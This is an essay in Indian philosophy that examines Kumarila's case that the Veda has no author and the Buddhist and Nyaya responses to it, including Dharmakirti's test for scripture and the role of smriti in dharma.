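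Even if the argument against human teachers succeeded, it would favor the Veda only if the Veda had no human author. The sect could then say that nobody composed its scripture either, and that its founder only recited what he had learned from his own teacher. The doctrine of intrinsic validity could not settle that dispute, because each side would have a definite cognition that its own text had no author.

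## Whether the Veda has an author

Shabara trusts a reliable person's word about things people can observe, but he compares human statements about unseen matters to what people born blind say about colours. Kumarila adds that when a statement is false, the fault lies entirely with the speaker. *Sur l’incréation et les versions réalistes de la relation*, a French study of the doctrine and its Buddhist critics, reports that Kumarila's works list human faults, including greed, anger, pride, drunkenness and hunger. If nobody composed the Veda, it cannot contain errors caused by such faults.

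In the argument, authorlessness rules out defeaters that come from a fault in the source. In verses 184–185 of the codana chapter, Kumarila concludes that the awareness an injunction produces is a means of knowledge because its causes are free from faults, as are the causes of a sound inference or an honest man's report. To use this against rival scriptures, he needs reasons to think that the Veda in particular has no author.

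### The missing author

One reason is that nobody remembers an author. Parthasarathi explains that if there had been one, the people of his time would have seen him and told others, who would have told others in turn. Reciters would still remember him, as they remember Manu. According to *Sur l'éternité du Veda*, another chapter of the French study, Dharmakirti's commentators credit this argument to Jaimini, but it first appears as a passing remark in Shabara.

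An obvious objection is that the Veda may have had an author whom people forgot, as most proverbs did. The Vrittikara's opponent argues similarly that people who only want to use words have no reason to remember who invented them. Kumarila allows that this may be true in everyday matters, but he denies it for the Veda, because its words concern things beyond experience and people could not have acted on them without remembering whose words they were.

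That is plausible for the first generation, since a man about to give his cattle to priests will probably ask on whose authority he should do so. It is less plausible for his great-grandchildren, who would be doing what their family had always done. Kumarila's own theory of knowledge also makes an author easier to forget, because if a student who understands a command needs no further support for it, he has no need to ask who composed it. Forgetting the author would also make the text more credible, since Kumarila regards human authorship as a reason to distrust a text's claims about heaven.

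Some passages of the Veda name an author, the god Prajapati. Kumarila replies that they belong to the parts of the text that praise a rite to encourage people to perform it, and that nobody should take them as reports. In his view, later readers got the idea that Prajapati was the author from this praise, and the reciters handed down no memory of him composing anything.

The names of the Vedic recensions, the versions that different schools recite, are another difficulty. One is called the Kathaka, after a man named Katha. Shabara answers that people can name a text after someone who taught it exceptionally well. Tradition says that Vaishampayana studied all the recensions, while Katha taught only this one and so became the expert on it. People similarly speak of Grimms' fairy tales, although the brothers collected the stories and did not invent them. So the name doesn't prove that Katha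 was the author. (Somebody did make up the fairy tales, of course.)

### An unbroken line of pupils

Kumarila's other main argument is that every recitation of the Veda follows a teacher's recitation, because it is a recitation of the Veda, like today's recitations. If this is true without exception, the Veda never began, because the first person to recite it would have had no teacher.

Pupils today learn the Veda from teachers, but it is hard to see how this could establish that every earlier reciter did too. In a village where everyone lights their fire from a neighbour's, somebody may still have lit the first one by rubbing two sticks together. Kumarila relies here on a principle he also uses against the Buddha, that people in the past had the same abilities as people now. He infers that since nobody today could create the Veda, nobody ever could. But people today compose long poems, and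 his opponents think that composing the Veda took no more than that.

Pupils also learned the epic *Mahabharata* from teachers, so the same argument would show that it has no author either. Kumarila answers that people firmly remember its author, Vyasa. His answer is reasonable, but it means that the line of pupils is evidence only when nobody remembers an author, so the second argument depends on the first.

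In the Tantravarttika, Kumarila has an opponent apply the whole case for an authorless Veda to Buddhist scripture. The opponent says that nobody remembers an author of the Buddha's words, and that people call them "the Buddha's" because he expounded them, as Katha expounded the Kathaka, or discovered them. Kumarila's first response is mostly abuse. He says that the Buddhists are copying the Mimamsakas out of jealousy, that their scriptures are full of bad grammar, and that people who believe everything lasts only a moment can't have an eternal text. His serious reply is that people firmly remember the Buddha as an author.

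This works against actual Buddhists, who insist that the Buddha taught what he had found out for himself, but not against a sect that has always said its founder merely recited what he had learned from his teacher. Dharmakirti attacked the Mimamsa case along these lines. According to *Sur l'éternité du Veda*, he tried to show that whatever the Mimamsakas claim for the Veda, other people can claim for texts that the Mimamsakas regard as human.

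### Who named things first

The Vrittikara's opponent also suggests that somebody first attached words to things and then composed the Veda to use them. Aphorism 1.1.5 rules this out by calling the connection between a word and its meaning "original". Shabara takes this to mean that the word and the thing never both existed without the connection. The Vrittikara explains "original" as "authorless". He thinks a word is connected to its object only in the sense that it makes the object known, not physically.

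The Vrittikara again bases his argument on what people remember. The grammarian Panini made the word *vriddhi* a technical term for the vowels *ā*, *ai* and *au*, and readers understand it that way only because they accept what Panini laid down. If somebody had laid down the meanings of ordinary words, he says, their users would have to remember that person too. He adds that several inventors could not have met to agree on a language, and that a single inventor could not have imposed one on everybody.

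His best argument is that there must have been some words that nobody introduced, because teaching someone a new word requires words they already understand. Suppose a man decides to call a certain animal "cow" and wants to tell his neighbour. He has to say something like "this is called a cow", and the neighbour must already understand "this" and "called". If somebody else had invented those words, that person would have faced the same problem.

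A Vaisheshika objection is that if words had their meanings by nature, we would understand them the first time we heard them. The Vrittikara replies that people still have to learn the connection between a word and its meaning. Children learn it by listening to adults talk to each other. Those adults learned it the same way, and so on without a beginning.

This reply weakens the argument about the first lesson. A child learns to speak even though nobody can explain the first words to him in words. A neighbour could presumably learn "cow" in the same way if the inventor kept pointing at the animal and repeating the sound. The Vrittikara could say that the cases differ, because the child listens to people who already understand one another. But when schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together, starting in the late 1970s, the children developed a sign language that no adult had taught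 them. They started from gestures, which can get attention without being words.

Even if the Vrittikara is right that nobody made the connection between words and their meanings, this applies to every word, including the words of poems whose authors are known. Parthasarathi himself raises the objection that the argument does not show that nobody made the Veda. Kumarila answers that the same method will also establish that Vedic sentences are permanent. He then turns to the missing author and the line of pupils, so aphorism 1.1.5 does not establish by itself that the Veda is authorless.

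### Composed sentences

A critic can also infer that the Veda has an author:

1. The Veda has an author;
2. because it consists of words that form sentences;
3. whatever consists of such words has an author, as in the case of the *Kumarasambhava*, a poem by Kalidasa;
4. the Veda consists of such words;
5. therefore it has an author.

Mallishena uses this example in *Syadvada Manjari*. He also quotes a verse which says that syllables come from the palate and that a palate belongs to a person. He thinks that if we heard a text sounding by itself, we should suspect an unseen speaker.

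By Kumarila's own standards, the inference from other texts that the Veda has an author is respectable. It has a sign that everyone can observe and many examples. Nobody has found a text without an author, unless the Veda is one, which is the point in dispute. In the Shlokavarttika he opposes this inference with his argument about the line of pupils. At best, that leaves two equally strong inferences with opposite conclusions.

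He takes a different approach in a passage of the Tantravarttika that Yoshimizu translates, where he admits that nobody can positively prove the Veda to be authorless. If human reasoning could prove it, reasoning would rank above the Veda and damage its authority. He says the inference from composed sentences appeals only to people outside the Vedic tradition who have never perceived what the text is like. He quotes the openings of three Vedas and says that no intelligent person who hears even the beginning could think the Veda man-made. In his view, students, teachers and bystanders all recognise this for themselves whenever they attend to the words and their meanings. His term for this recognition, *svasamvedya*, recalls the Buddhist term for the mind's awareness of itself, and Yoshimizu thinks he chose it to use the Buddhists' vocabulary against them.

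The admission weakens Kumarila's position less than one might expect, because he presumes the injunctions valid until refuted and so needs only to stop his opponents from proving that there was an author. However, the inference from composed sentences to an author looks like such a proof, and he answers it by appealing to an experience that his opponents say they have not had.

Some Buddhists had presumably heard the Veda recited too, since Yoshimizu mentions that many monks came from brahmin families. In *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, Jha's translation of Kamalashila's commentary, the Buddhist reply to the appeal to the Veda's special qualities is that somebody may have been able to compose a work with those qualities. One could add that very old poetry generally sounds unlike anything people write now, because language changes. Even if no one a listener knows could have composed the hymns, someone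 in the distant past might have been able to.

Kumarila's appeal to experience is also hard to reconcile with his treatment of yogis. When a yogi says that he sees dharma for himself, Kumarila replies that such things are beyond the range of perception. He could reply that the reciter, unlike the yogi, is only listening to sounds. But the reciter claims to recognise that nobody ever composed the text, which is not something he can hear.

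### Truth without a speaker

Dharmakirti argued that the Mimamsakas' position would not be helped even if the Veda had no author. They say that false statements come from people's faults. He replied that experience also shows that people with virtues such as compassion tell the truth, so truth depends on speakers just as falsehood does. Without a speaker, there would be no ground for either, and the Veda would be meaningless or might even be false.

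Kumarila denies that trusting the Veda is like trusting a boatman who tells a traveller about fruit. On his view, a speaker's virtues only rule out faults, so the boatman's honesty only removes the traveller's doubt. He holds that the Veda has no author whose faults could raise such a doubt, so its hearers don't need that reassurance.

Suppose the wind blows sand into letters that read "There is a well behind the hill." Nobody is trying to deceive the reader, but nobody would rely on the message, because it wasn't written by someone who knew where the wells are. The boatman was trustworthy because he knew the river as well as being honest. If the Veda has no author, it can't contain errors caused by an author's ignorance, but an author's knowledge also can't be a reason to trust it.

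A Mimamsaka could reply that we distrust the letters in the sand because we know the wind made them, and the wind has nothing to do with wells. The Veda has no maker of any kind, so there is no comparable reason to distrust it. The critic will then ask what connects its words with heaven, if neither an author's knowledge nor anything else does. Kumarila would reject the question, since he says no cognition needs outside support of this kind. So the lack of an author makes the Veda more trustworthy only if the doctrine of intrinsic validity is true. Someone who thinks that testimony needs a knowledgeable speaker will trust a text without an author less than one with a good author.

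### "Let him eat dog's meat"

Dharmakirti also argued that a text without an author has no meaning. In a verse from *Traduction française annotée de PVSV 107,14–141,17*, a French translation of part of his first work, he says that words have no necessary connection with things and indicate only what the speaker intends. He compares them to gestures, which have meaning because people have agreed on it. If nobody intended anything by the Veda, its words would indicate nothing.

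Dharmakirti's argument does not depend entirely on this theory. Even if the words of the Veda have a fixed meaning by nature, people still have to find out what it is, and nobody can ask the author. He asks how anyone knows that "one who desires heaven should offer the agnihotra" does not mean that one should eat dog's meat. He chose the example to offend, because brahmins regarded dogs as impure.

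In Kamalashila and Jha (1939), the Mimamsa side immediately replies that this contradicts plain experience, since people who hear the sentence do understand that performing the agnihotra leads to heaven. The Buddhist answers that they understand it only because somebody explained it to them, relying on human conventions. If the sentence conveyed its meaning by itself, as a lamp lights up a room, nobody would need to have it explained.

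A better reply is that the Veda uses the same words as ordinary people. Kumarila says that "agnihotra" means the same thing in Valabhi, in the west of India, as in Pataliputra, far to the east. A child learns "fire", "offer" and "desire" from the conversation of adults, who never use "offer" to mean "eat" or any of these words to mean "dog", so he already knows most of the vocabulary when he later studies the Veda.

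This answers the dog's meat objection only if the Mimamsakas always follow ordinary usage, and they do not. The Veda contains the sentence "Babara Pravahani desired", and an ordinary reader would take Pravahani to be the son of a man called Pravahana. In that case the text could not be older than Babara. As Bronkhorst reports in *The Origin of Mīmāmsā as a School of Thought*, Shabara replies that nobody knows of any such Pravahana. He derives "Pravahani" from a verb for carrying, takes "Babara" to imitate a sound, perhaps that of the wind, and concludes that the words refer to something eternal. He also says that sentences such as "The trees sat down for a sacrificial session" are not literally true and merely praise the rite.

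Shabara interprets a man's name as referring to the wind, so he is poorly placed to dismiss the dog's meat reading as far-fetched. He does have a principle for when to depart from the ordinary sense, namely that the Veda has no beginning and so can't mention anyone who was born. But he can't use an interpretation based on that principle as evidence that the Veda has no beginning. The injunctions raise less difficulty than the stories, because they can be taken in their ordinary sense without implying a date for the Veda.

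Dharmakirti then turns to the Veda's interpreters. He says the Veda's words do not speak to people directly, so the Mimamsakas rely on learned men such as Jaimini and Shabara. If these men know by themselves what the Veda means about things beyond the senses, then humans can know such things without the Veda, and the Mimamsakas have no reason to deny that the Buddha could. If they do not know, they are like blind men leading the blind. The argument is meant to reduce the Veda to what *Can the Veda speak?* (Eltschinger, Krasser and Taber 2012) calls a "mute book".

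This dilemma assumes that the meaning of a sentence about heaven is itself beyond the senses, which seems wrong. A man can understand "there are people living on the other side of the ocean" without having crossed it, because he knows the words and how they fit together. In the same way, Jaimini could know what the sentence about the agnihotra means without special knowledge of heaven. He could work it out from grammar, ordinary usage and comparison with other passages, which is what Mimamsakas spend most of their time doing. He would need special knowledge only to confirm independently that the sentence is true, and the Mimamsakas do not claim that he confirmed it.

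Dharmakirti's argument is stronger when the ordinary meanings of the words allow more than one reading. If two servants disagree about what their master's order means, they can ask him. Kumarila and Prabhakara disagreed about whether "one who desires heaven should sacrifice" tells a man how to get something he wants or obliges him to sacrifice, though both knew Sanskrit well. Both held that the Veda has no author, so they could not appeal to what an author meant. They could say that one of them had missed the text's correct meaning, but they had only rules of interpretation for finding it, and people disagree about those rules too.

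### What the doctrine was for

The idea of an authorless Veda is strange even by the standards of other Indian schools. Bronkhorst points out that those schools also thought the universe had no beginning, but believed it was periodically destroyed and created again, which the Mimamsakas denied. He suggests that the doctrine helped the Mimamsakas in debate. Brahmins who performed sacrifices needed the support of kings, and might have to defend themselves at court against Buddhists who made fun of Vedic myths. If the Veda has no beginning, it can't record any event, because an event has to happen before anyone can record it. The brahmins could therefore say that only an ignorant person would take the myths literally, and keep the rites without having to defend the stories.

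Bronkhorst offers this as a hypothesis. He also thinks the idea of a beginningless Veda may be older than Mimamsa, though he holds that only the Mimamsakas drew such far-reaching conclusions from it.

Sheldon Pollock, a historian of Sanskrit culture, gives the doctrine a more political function in *Mīmāṃsā and the Problem of History in Traditional India* (1989). He argues that the Mimamsakas knew about history but denied its importance, whereas scholars had often said that traditional India lacked a sense of history. To keep the Veda eternal, the Mimamsakas had to deny that it referred to particular people and events. Because the Veda was the model of authoritative knowledge, writers in other fields made their own works resemble it by leaving out dates and circumstances. This protected the authority of the brahmins, because people who believe that nobody made a rule can't ask whom its maker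 meant it to benefit or whether it has outlived the time it was made for.

The argument explains well why brahmins would have found the doctrine convenient. It does not show that Kumarila held the doctrine for this reason, or that it is false, since a convenient belief can be true. One of Bronkhorst's examples, a hymn of the Rigveda, also complicates the argument. The hymn says that the brahmin came from the mouth of a primordial giant and the servant from his feet, and brahmins used this story to justify dividing society into classes. By refusing to take such stories literally, the Mimamsakas gave up useful propaganda. But they kept the commands, which assign different duties to different classes without offering any story that a critic could attack.

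Mohanty reads the doctrine more sympathetically, as an insight about interpretation. On his reading, calling a text authorless means that its meaning does not depend on what its composer was thinking. Readers within a tradition deal with the text itself, and it shapes the questions they ask. Similarly, judges applying an old statute look at its wording and how it fits with other laws, and they may not know or care what each legislator was thinking.

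This is probably the most useful version of the doctrine for someone who doesn't accept the Veda. It gives the Mimamsakas a good answer to Dharmakirti's claim that words mean nothing without an intention, and it fits their practice of settling questions by rules of interpretation. But it makes authorlessness a way of reading, which people could apply to a text that had an author. Judges who ignore what legislators were thinking still know that legislators wrote the statute and may have made mistakes in it. Kumarila needs the Veda to have had no author at all, so that nobody's mistake could have got into the sentence about heaven.

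## Scripture trusted for its speaker: Nyaya and Buddhist accounts

Kumarila thought people could trust the Veda about heaven because nobody had composed it. Nyaya philosophers thought instead that the Veda deserves belief because its author knew about heaven and told the truth. Buddhists gave similar reasons for believing the Buddha.

Both groups used inference in a way that Kumarila's argument about the missing example does not rule out. Someone might infer that the *sentence* saying the agnihotra leads to heaven is true because a trustworthy person composed it, rather than infer directly that the ritual has this result. The sign is the author's trustworthiness, which people have often seen go together with truth, for instance when a good doctor's advice works. This inference shows only whose word to accept, and the hearer then learns about heaven from the sentence.

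### Robbers, doctors and seers

Nyaya requires a trustworthy speaker, one who knows the matter and wants to report it truthfully. This requirement goes back to aphorism 1.1.7 of the *Nyaya Sutra*, the school's founding text. Vatsyayana's commentary, which Jha translates in *Gautama's Nyayasutras*, adds that the speaker must be able to express what he knows. He does not have to be morally good. The Nyaya writer Vachaspati Mishra gives the example of a robber who has taken everything a traveller owns and is then asked the way. The robber gives correct directions because he knows the road and no longer has a motive to mislead. Udayana, a Nyaya philosopher of about 1000 who commented on Vachaspati, says that we can be sure of an ordinary person's knowledge, honesty and clarity only after finding them in him repeatedly.

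Vatsyayana recognises two kinds of testimony, one about things people perceive in this world and one about things they only believe to exist in the next. A robber, for example, can be trustworthy about the road, but people would not ask him about heaven. He thinks aphorism 1.1.8 mentions both kinds of testimony so that nobody will suppose that only the first gives knowledge.

Jayanta explains why the second kind needs more support. He does not think people should check everything they hear. In an example that Picascia (2023) discusses in *Our epistemic dependence on others*, a patient who refused every prescription until he had independent evidence for it would stay ill longer. If he takes the medicine, he will soon find out whether it works. Ordinary people can't test claims about heaven this way, and the scriptures disagree about such things, so a reasonable person will have doubts. Jayanta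 thinks this person must then confirm that the scripture's author is trustworthy.

### The argument from medicine

Vatsyayana first defends the Veda against charges of falsehood, contradiction and repetition. The charge of falsehood concerns failed rites, which he blames on mistakes in the performance. The charge of contradiction concerns the agnihotra, which the rules allow a man to offer after sunrise, although one passage says a dog eats the oblation if he does. Vatsyayana explains that this warning is for a man who has chosen to offer before sunrise and later changes the time. The charge of repetition concerns a rite in which the priest recites the first and last of eleven verses three times each. Vatsyayana replies that this brings the total to the fifteen that the rite requires.

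Kumarila could have stopped there, since he held that a cognition is valid until something defeats it. Vatsyayana goes on to give a positive argument, based on aphorism 2.1.68, which compares the Veda to medical texts and spells. People who follow the medical texts get the promised results, and Vatsyayana believes that spells against poison, ghosts and thunderbolts work too. He credits this success to the seers who taught them, saying that they saw how things really are, felt compassion for creatures who had no other way of learning it, and wanted to describe it truthfully. He says the same seers taught the rest of the Veda.

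In five steps, the inference is:

1. The Veda's statements about unseen things are true;
2. because these seers taught them;
3. whatever these seers taught is true, as in the case of the medical texts;
4. these seers taught the Veda's statements about unseen things;
5. therefore those statements are true.

Vatsyayana adds that people can check some of the Veda's own promises, such as the promise that a man who wants a village can get one by sacrificing. In a passage that Dezso (2004) translates in *Much Ado About Religion*, Jayanta reports that his grandfather performed this rite and obtained the village of Gauramulaka immediately afterwards. This is not very strong evidence, because the grandfather's father had been a king's minister, and a family with such connections might well have acquired a village without the rite.

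A Mimamsaka objects that the Veda is trustworthy because it is eternal, not because of who taught it. Vatsyayana replies that the Mimamsakas think ordinary words are eternal too, so if being eternal made words true, even lies would be true. Kumarila can answer that a lie is the speaker's fault, and that the Veda has no speaker.

### Whether success in one field supports trust in another

Kumarila's more serious objection is that being right about things people can test does not show that someone is right about things people cannot test. He had already said of the Buddha that a man who is good at grammar may know no astronomy. Applied to the medical texts, the objection is that every example supporting the third step concerns something people can find out, so the seers' statements may be true only about such things. Similarly, someone who had seen only damp wood burn might conclude that all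 fire gives off smoke, and be wrong about a red-hot iron ball.

If people applied this objection everywhere, they could hardly trust anyone. A traveller who has found a map accurate for thirty villages can reasonably trust it for the thirty-first, but he assumes that the mapmaker surveyed them all in the same way. If the map also showed the roads of heaven, its accuracy about villages would give him no reason to trust it about those roads, because a surveyor cannot measure them. Success in one field therefore supports trust in another only if the same ability probably explains both.

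The medical analogy does badly by this standard. Physicians can learn which remedies work by trying them on patients over many generations, and that would explain the success of the medical texts without providing any evidence about heaven. A Naiyayika could reply that there are too many herbs and mixtures for anyone to have tried them all, so the seers must have had extraordinary insight. But physicians need not try every mixture to find some that work.

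*पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः* ("The Naiyayikas on the Veda's having an author"), a post on the dispute, explains that Naiyayikas tended to answer the objection by treating trustworthiness as omniscience. The medical texts would then be evidence that their teacher knew everything, including dharma. Omniscience would include knowledge of heaven as well as medicine, but it is a much larger conclusion to draw from the same evidence, since an experienced doctor could be expected to cure a fever without it.

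### God as the author

Jayanta gave up the argument in its original form, as Freschi (2012) notes in *Nyāya approach to the validity of Sacred Texts*. He thought that human beings such as the physician Charaka had written the medical texts but that God had composed the Veda, so Charaka's success could not show directly that the Veda's author was reliable. Jayanta kept the medical texts only as an example of the general rule that a text by a trustworthy author is true. He held that God is the only such author of a sacred text.

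The related Vaisheshika school left the author's identity less clear. Prashastapada cites one of the school's aphorisms for the view that the Veda's sentences, like other sentences, result from "intelligent action" (Jha's translation). Another aphorism, in *Vaisheshika-sutra with Commentary*, bases the Veda's authority on its being the word of "that", which readers can take to mean God or dharma. Chateerjee's *Nyaya Theory of Knowledge* describes how later Nyaya divides testimony into the words of God in the Veda and the words of everyone else.

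An omniscient God would know what the agnihotra leads to, but as the lecture *Can human beings receive knowledge* points out, the Naiyayikas then had to argue that such a God exists and cares about human beings. Udayana did this most famously, in his *Nyayakusumanjali*. One of his arguments is that effects such as pots have a maker who knows his materials, so the earth, being an effect, must have one too. Another starts from the belief, which the Mimamsakas rejected, that the world is periodically destroyed and created again. Each destruction would break the line of teachers and pupils on which Kumarila relied, so someone would have to teach the Veda again, and Udayana trusts only God to do this.

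Udayana also had to show that God is honest. In a comment that Jha quotes, he says that the proof that an omniscient person exists also proves that this person is free from ignorance, love, hatred and other defects. This is easy to accept for ignorance but harder for the other defects, because a potter may know all about clay and still cheat his customers. Perhaps a being who lacks nothing has no motive to lie. Even so, the argument about pots concerns only whoever made the earth. A believer in another scripture could agree that this maker is honest but say that he composed that scripture instead of the Veda.

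### Many scriptures

In the *Nyayamanjari*, his main work, Jayanta considers the possibility that God composed several scriptures. On this view, one God, out of compassion, taught different people in different ways, and they know him by different names, including those of the Buddha and the Jina. To count as one of these scriptures, a text must have a long tradition and wide acceptance among respectable people, and it must not be a recent invention or a product of greed.

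This had practical consequences in Kashmir, where Jayanta was an adviser to King Shankaravarman (883–902). According to Dezso, Jayanta played a great part in banishing the Black-Blanket sect, whose men and women wrapped themselves together in a single dark cloth. Jayanta writes that the king suppressed the practice because he knew it was unprecedented, and that the king did not treat the Jains this way.

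A rule against new scriptures keeps out fraudulent sects, but every scripture was new once, unless the Mimamsakas are right that the Veda had no beginning. It is also hard to see how one God could have composed both a text that commands animal sacrifice and a text that condemns it. A defender could compare God to a doctor who gives two patients different medicines. That may work for commands, but Nyaya philosophers believe in a lasting self and Buddhists deny that there is one, and these views can't both be true. If God taught one of these groups something false for its own good, then a scripture can come from God and still be false.

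### Dharmakirti's test

The Buddhist Dignaga had also inferred a statement's truth from its speaker's trustworthiness. An opponent asked what someone who has never seen heaven could learn about from such a statement, other than his own idea of heaven. Picascia, following Krasser, reads Dignaga as answering that trustworthy people are as reliable about what we can't check as about what we can.

Dharmakirti saw a problem with trusting scripture because of its speaker. He argued that people tell the truth or lie because of virtues and faults in their minds, which nobody else can observe. Behaviour is not a reliable sign of these, because people can fake it. A record of being right is not enough either, since someone who is trustworthy in one situation may make mistakes in another. His argument is very close to Kumarila's objection, although he was the most important philosopher on the opposing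 side.

Dharmakirti therefore proposed a test of the text in his *Pramanavarttika* (1.213–217). He writes in verse 214 that a text is worth examining only if it is coherent, offers a practicable method and promises something people want. His own commentary gives examples of texts that fail, such as one that recommends curing poison with a jewel from the hood of the snake king Takshaka, or one that teaches how to examine a crow's teeth.

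The test depends on a division of objects into three kinds, which Tillemans (1999) explains in *Scripture, Logic, Language*. Some objects, such as pots and colours, are perceptible. Others are imperceptible but open to ordinary inference, such as the fact that everything is impermanent. The third kind are "radically inaccessible", such as the various heavens and the details of which act leads to which result. Dharmakirti allows people to rely on scripture only for the third kind. He thinks the Mimamsakas misuse scripture when they quote the Veda to settle whether sound is permanent, because reasoning can settle that.

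According to verse 215, a scripture passes if neither perception nor ordinary inference contradicts it and its statements about inaccessible things do not contradict one another. According to verse 216, people may then infer that the scripture is reliable about things they can't check, because it has proved reliable about things they can. In verse 217 Dharmakirti offers another version, in which the scripture has to be right on the "principal point", which for him is the four noble truths.

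Tillemans finds a precedent in the earlier Buddhist Aryadeva, who told people with doubts about the Buddha's more remote teachings to gain confidence from his teaching of emptiness, which they could confirm by reasoning. Aryadeva also argued that teachers who are wrong about things reasoning can decide must be wrong about harder things too. This goes too far, because someone who reasons badly may still be right about heaven by chance. But if a teacher is supposed to be omniscient, a single error would refute that claim, which no number of correct statements could prove.

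Dharmakirti mentions the Samkhya and Vaisheshika theories of what the world consists of as doctrines that reasoning refutes, so he would reject a scripture that taught them. But the Veda, as Kumarila reads it, would probably pass the test. He bases its authority on its commands, and his school reads awkward stories and descriptions as praise of the rites. The command to perform the agnihotra contradicts nothing that anyone can see or infer, but only because so little in it can be checked, which is a weakness of the test. The version in verse 217 is more demanding, since it requires a scripture to be right about something important.

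### "For want of another way"

Dharmakirti attacked an argument that looks much like his own. In a later passage of the *Pramanavarttika*, which Eltschinger, Krasser and Taber translated, someone defends the Veda by arguing that its sentence "fire is a remedy for cold" is true, so the rest must be true as well. Dharmakirti compares this to concluding that all the rice in a pot is cooked because some of it is. He adds that a man who talks a great deal is bound to say something true.

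His own test is better than this because it requires every checkable statement to survive, not just one. But it still makes the same kind of inference from the statements that can be checked to those that can't. The grains in a pot have all been over the same fire, whereas the Buddha presumably reached one set of truths by reasoning and would have needed some other ability to learn which act leads to which heaven.

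Dharmakirti accepts the point. In verse 216 he says that people treat scripture as a source of inference because they have no other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011) cites his remark elsewhere that scripture has "no claim to certainty", unlike a genuine inference. His commentator Shakyabuddhi explains that people who want to set out on the religious path need scripture, though no objective fact guarantees that it is right. Similarly, a man lost in a forest who has to go somewhere might follow a stranger who has been right about the last three turnings, without knowing whether the stranger is right about the next one.

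Dharmakirti concedes most of Kumarila's objection. He agrees that success on testable matters does not give knowledge of untestable ones, but he thinks it can still be rational to act without knowledge. That seems right when a person has to choose, and it is more reasonable to follow a text with no known errors than one with several. The argument is less helpful if the Buddhist and Jain scriptures both pass this test, or to someone who sees no need to choose a religious path at all.

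Later Buddhists were less cautious. The Tibetan commentator Gyaltsab (1364–1432) turned the test into a formal proof that the Buddha's words about inaccessible things are reliable because his scripture passes the three examinations. Tibetan logic manuals classed such proofs with other valid reasons.

### What Dharmakirti thinks reason can prove

In the second chapter of the *Pramanavarttika*, Dharmakirti tries to prove the four noble truths instead of relying on scripture for them. He also tries to prove rebirth and the absence of a lasting self.

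The reasoning begins with impermanence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dharmakirti's best argument is that whatever exists has effects, and that a thing which never changed could not produce them. It could not produce them all at once, because it would then have no effects left to produce. Nor could it produce them one after another, because if it stayed the same while new effects appeared, its changing circumstances would be the real cause. The encyclopedia gives the example of an epidemiologist, who would not blame an outbreak on something that had been constant for years. So everything that exists changes from moment to moment, and there is no permanent self.

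The causal step is doubtful. Oxygen is in the room long before anyone strikes a match, but it is still part of the reason the match burns. An unchanging self could likewise be one cause among several.

If there is no lasting self, people's cravings rest on a mistake. According to Vincent Eltschinger, Dharmakirti held that ignorance makes people see sixteen false features in what the four truths describe, among them "lasting", "pleasant", "mine" and "I". People who see things this way crave them, and craving leads to suffering and further births. An insight that removes the mistake should also remove the craving and the suffering.

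Kumarila would ask for an example of a person whose suffering has ended for good. Dharmakirti can reply that he needs only the rule that an effect stops when its cause is gone, which anyone can observe when a fire runs out of fuel. He still has to show that craving is a necessary cause of all suffering, including suffering after death. People can see that craving makes them unhappy, but a toothache hurts whether or not they crave anything. Dharmakirti traces such pain to craving on the grounds that craving leads to rebirth, and only someone who has been born can have a toothache. His proof therefore depends on his argument that people are reborn.

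If the proof succeeded, it would refute the Mimamsa claim. Kumarila describes dharma as a means to the highest good, and Dharmakirti would have shown by reasoning alone that insight into the absence of a self is such a means. Dharmakirti agrees with Kumarila about the limits of inference only on the details.

### How far the schools agree

Dunne (2004), in *Foundations of Dharmakīrti's Philosophy*, observes that all the Indian theorists of knowledge he discusses gave scripture a special role as a way of learning what people could not find out otherwise. Much of this is about what happens after death. The schools can be compared on how they explain anyone's learning the particular results of particular acts.

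| School | Who knows the results directly | How ordinary people learn them | Why they may accept the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimamsa (Kumarila) | no human being | the Veda | nothing defeats it, and it has no author |
| Nyaya | God and sages | the Veda | its author is trustworthy |
| Vaisheshika | yogis | the Veda and law books | its speaker has authority |
| Jain | the omniscient Jina | the Jina's teaching | it conflicts with neither reason nor scripture |
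| Buddhist (Dharmakirti) | the Buddha | the Buddha's teaching, without certainty | it passes the test, and there is no other way |

None of these schools expects an ordinary person to infer that the agnihotra leads to heaven, or that a certain gift leads to a certain rebirth. The Jain Samantabhadra is a partial exception. His proof of omniscience starts from the claim that people can infer minute and distant things, and if he included the results of acts among these, he disagreed with everyone else in the table. The table omits the Charvakas because they did not believe that acts have such results. They could still agree that nobody can infer the agnihotra's result, since they thought it had none.

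Most of the schools may have agreed because each had a scripture to protect and wanted to keep some questions out of reach of its critics. That motive explains Dharmakirti's position less well. He recognised only perception and inference as sources of knowledge, so by placing the details of karma beyond both, he gave up the claim that Buddhists *know* them. Saying that reasoning could establish them, as he said of the four noble truths, would have suited him much better.

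## Tradition, custom and conscience as further sources

Kumarila respected the law code of Manu and quoted more than twenty of its verses. Yet Manu seems to contradict the claim that people know dharma only through the Veda. In verse 2.6, translated by Jha in *Manusmriti with the Commentary of Medhatithi*, Manu names four sources of dharma: the entire Veda, the "conscientious recollection" of righteous people versed in it, the practice of good people, and their self-satisfaction. He gives much the same list in verse 2.12.

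The wording of verse 2.6 suggests how the other three sources can be reconciled with the Mimamsa claim, because the recollection that counts is that of people who know the Veda. The Mimamsakas treated these sources as ways the Veda's teaching reaches people who haven't heard the relevant text. Similarly, a man may learn from his sister that their father's will leaves him the house, but he inherits it because of the will.

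### From a winter rite to an unheard text

"Smriti" means "recollection", and the Mimamsakas held that its authors were recollecting Vedic texts they had heard. In aphorism 1.3.1 an opponent rejects smriti altogether, arguing that dharma rests on the Veda and smriti is not part of it.

The commentators' test case is the Ashtaka, a rite for the ancestors. Manu tells people to worship their ancestors on the ashtaka days and on the day after each (4.150). The ashtaka days fall on the eighth day of the dark half of three or four winter months. No known Vedic text prescribes an ancestor rite of this name, and Shabara's opponent concludes that there was never such a text to recollect.

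Jaimini answers in aphorism 1.3.2 that smriti is authoritative because the same people follow both smriti and the Veda. People who keep the Ashtaka, for example, also perform the agnihotra and other rites the Veda prescribes, so they presumably have a Vedic source for the Ashtaka too.

Kumarila turns this into an argument by elimination, which Yoshimizu sets out. Manu might have included the Ashtaka because he was mistaken, had discovered its value himself, had been told about it, or wanted to deceive people, or because a Vedic injunction prescribed it. Mistake or deception would conflict with the whole community's trust in Manu. He could not have discovered its value himself, since Kumarila's attack on omniscience applies to Manu as much as to the Buddha. If another person told him, one can ask how that person knew. This leaves the injunction, which Kumarila also considers the simplest explanation.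 He calls this reasoning postulation, although the aphorism uses the word for inference.

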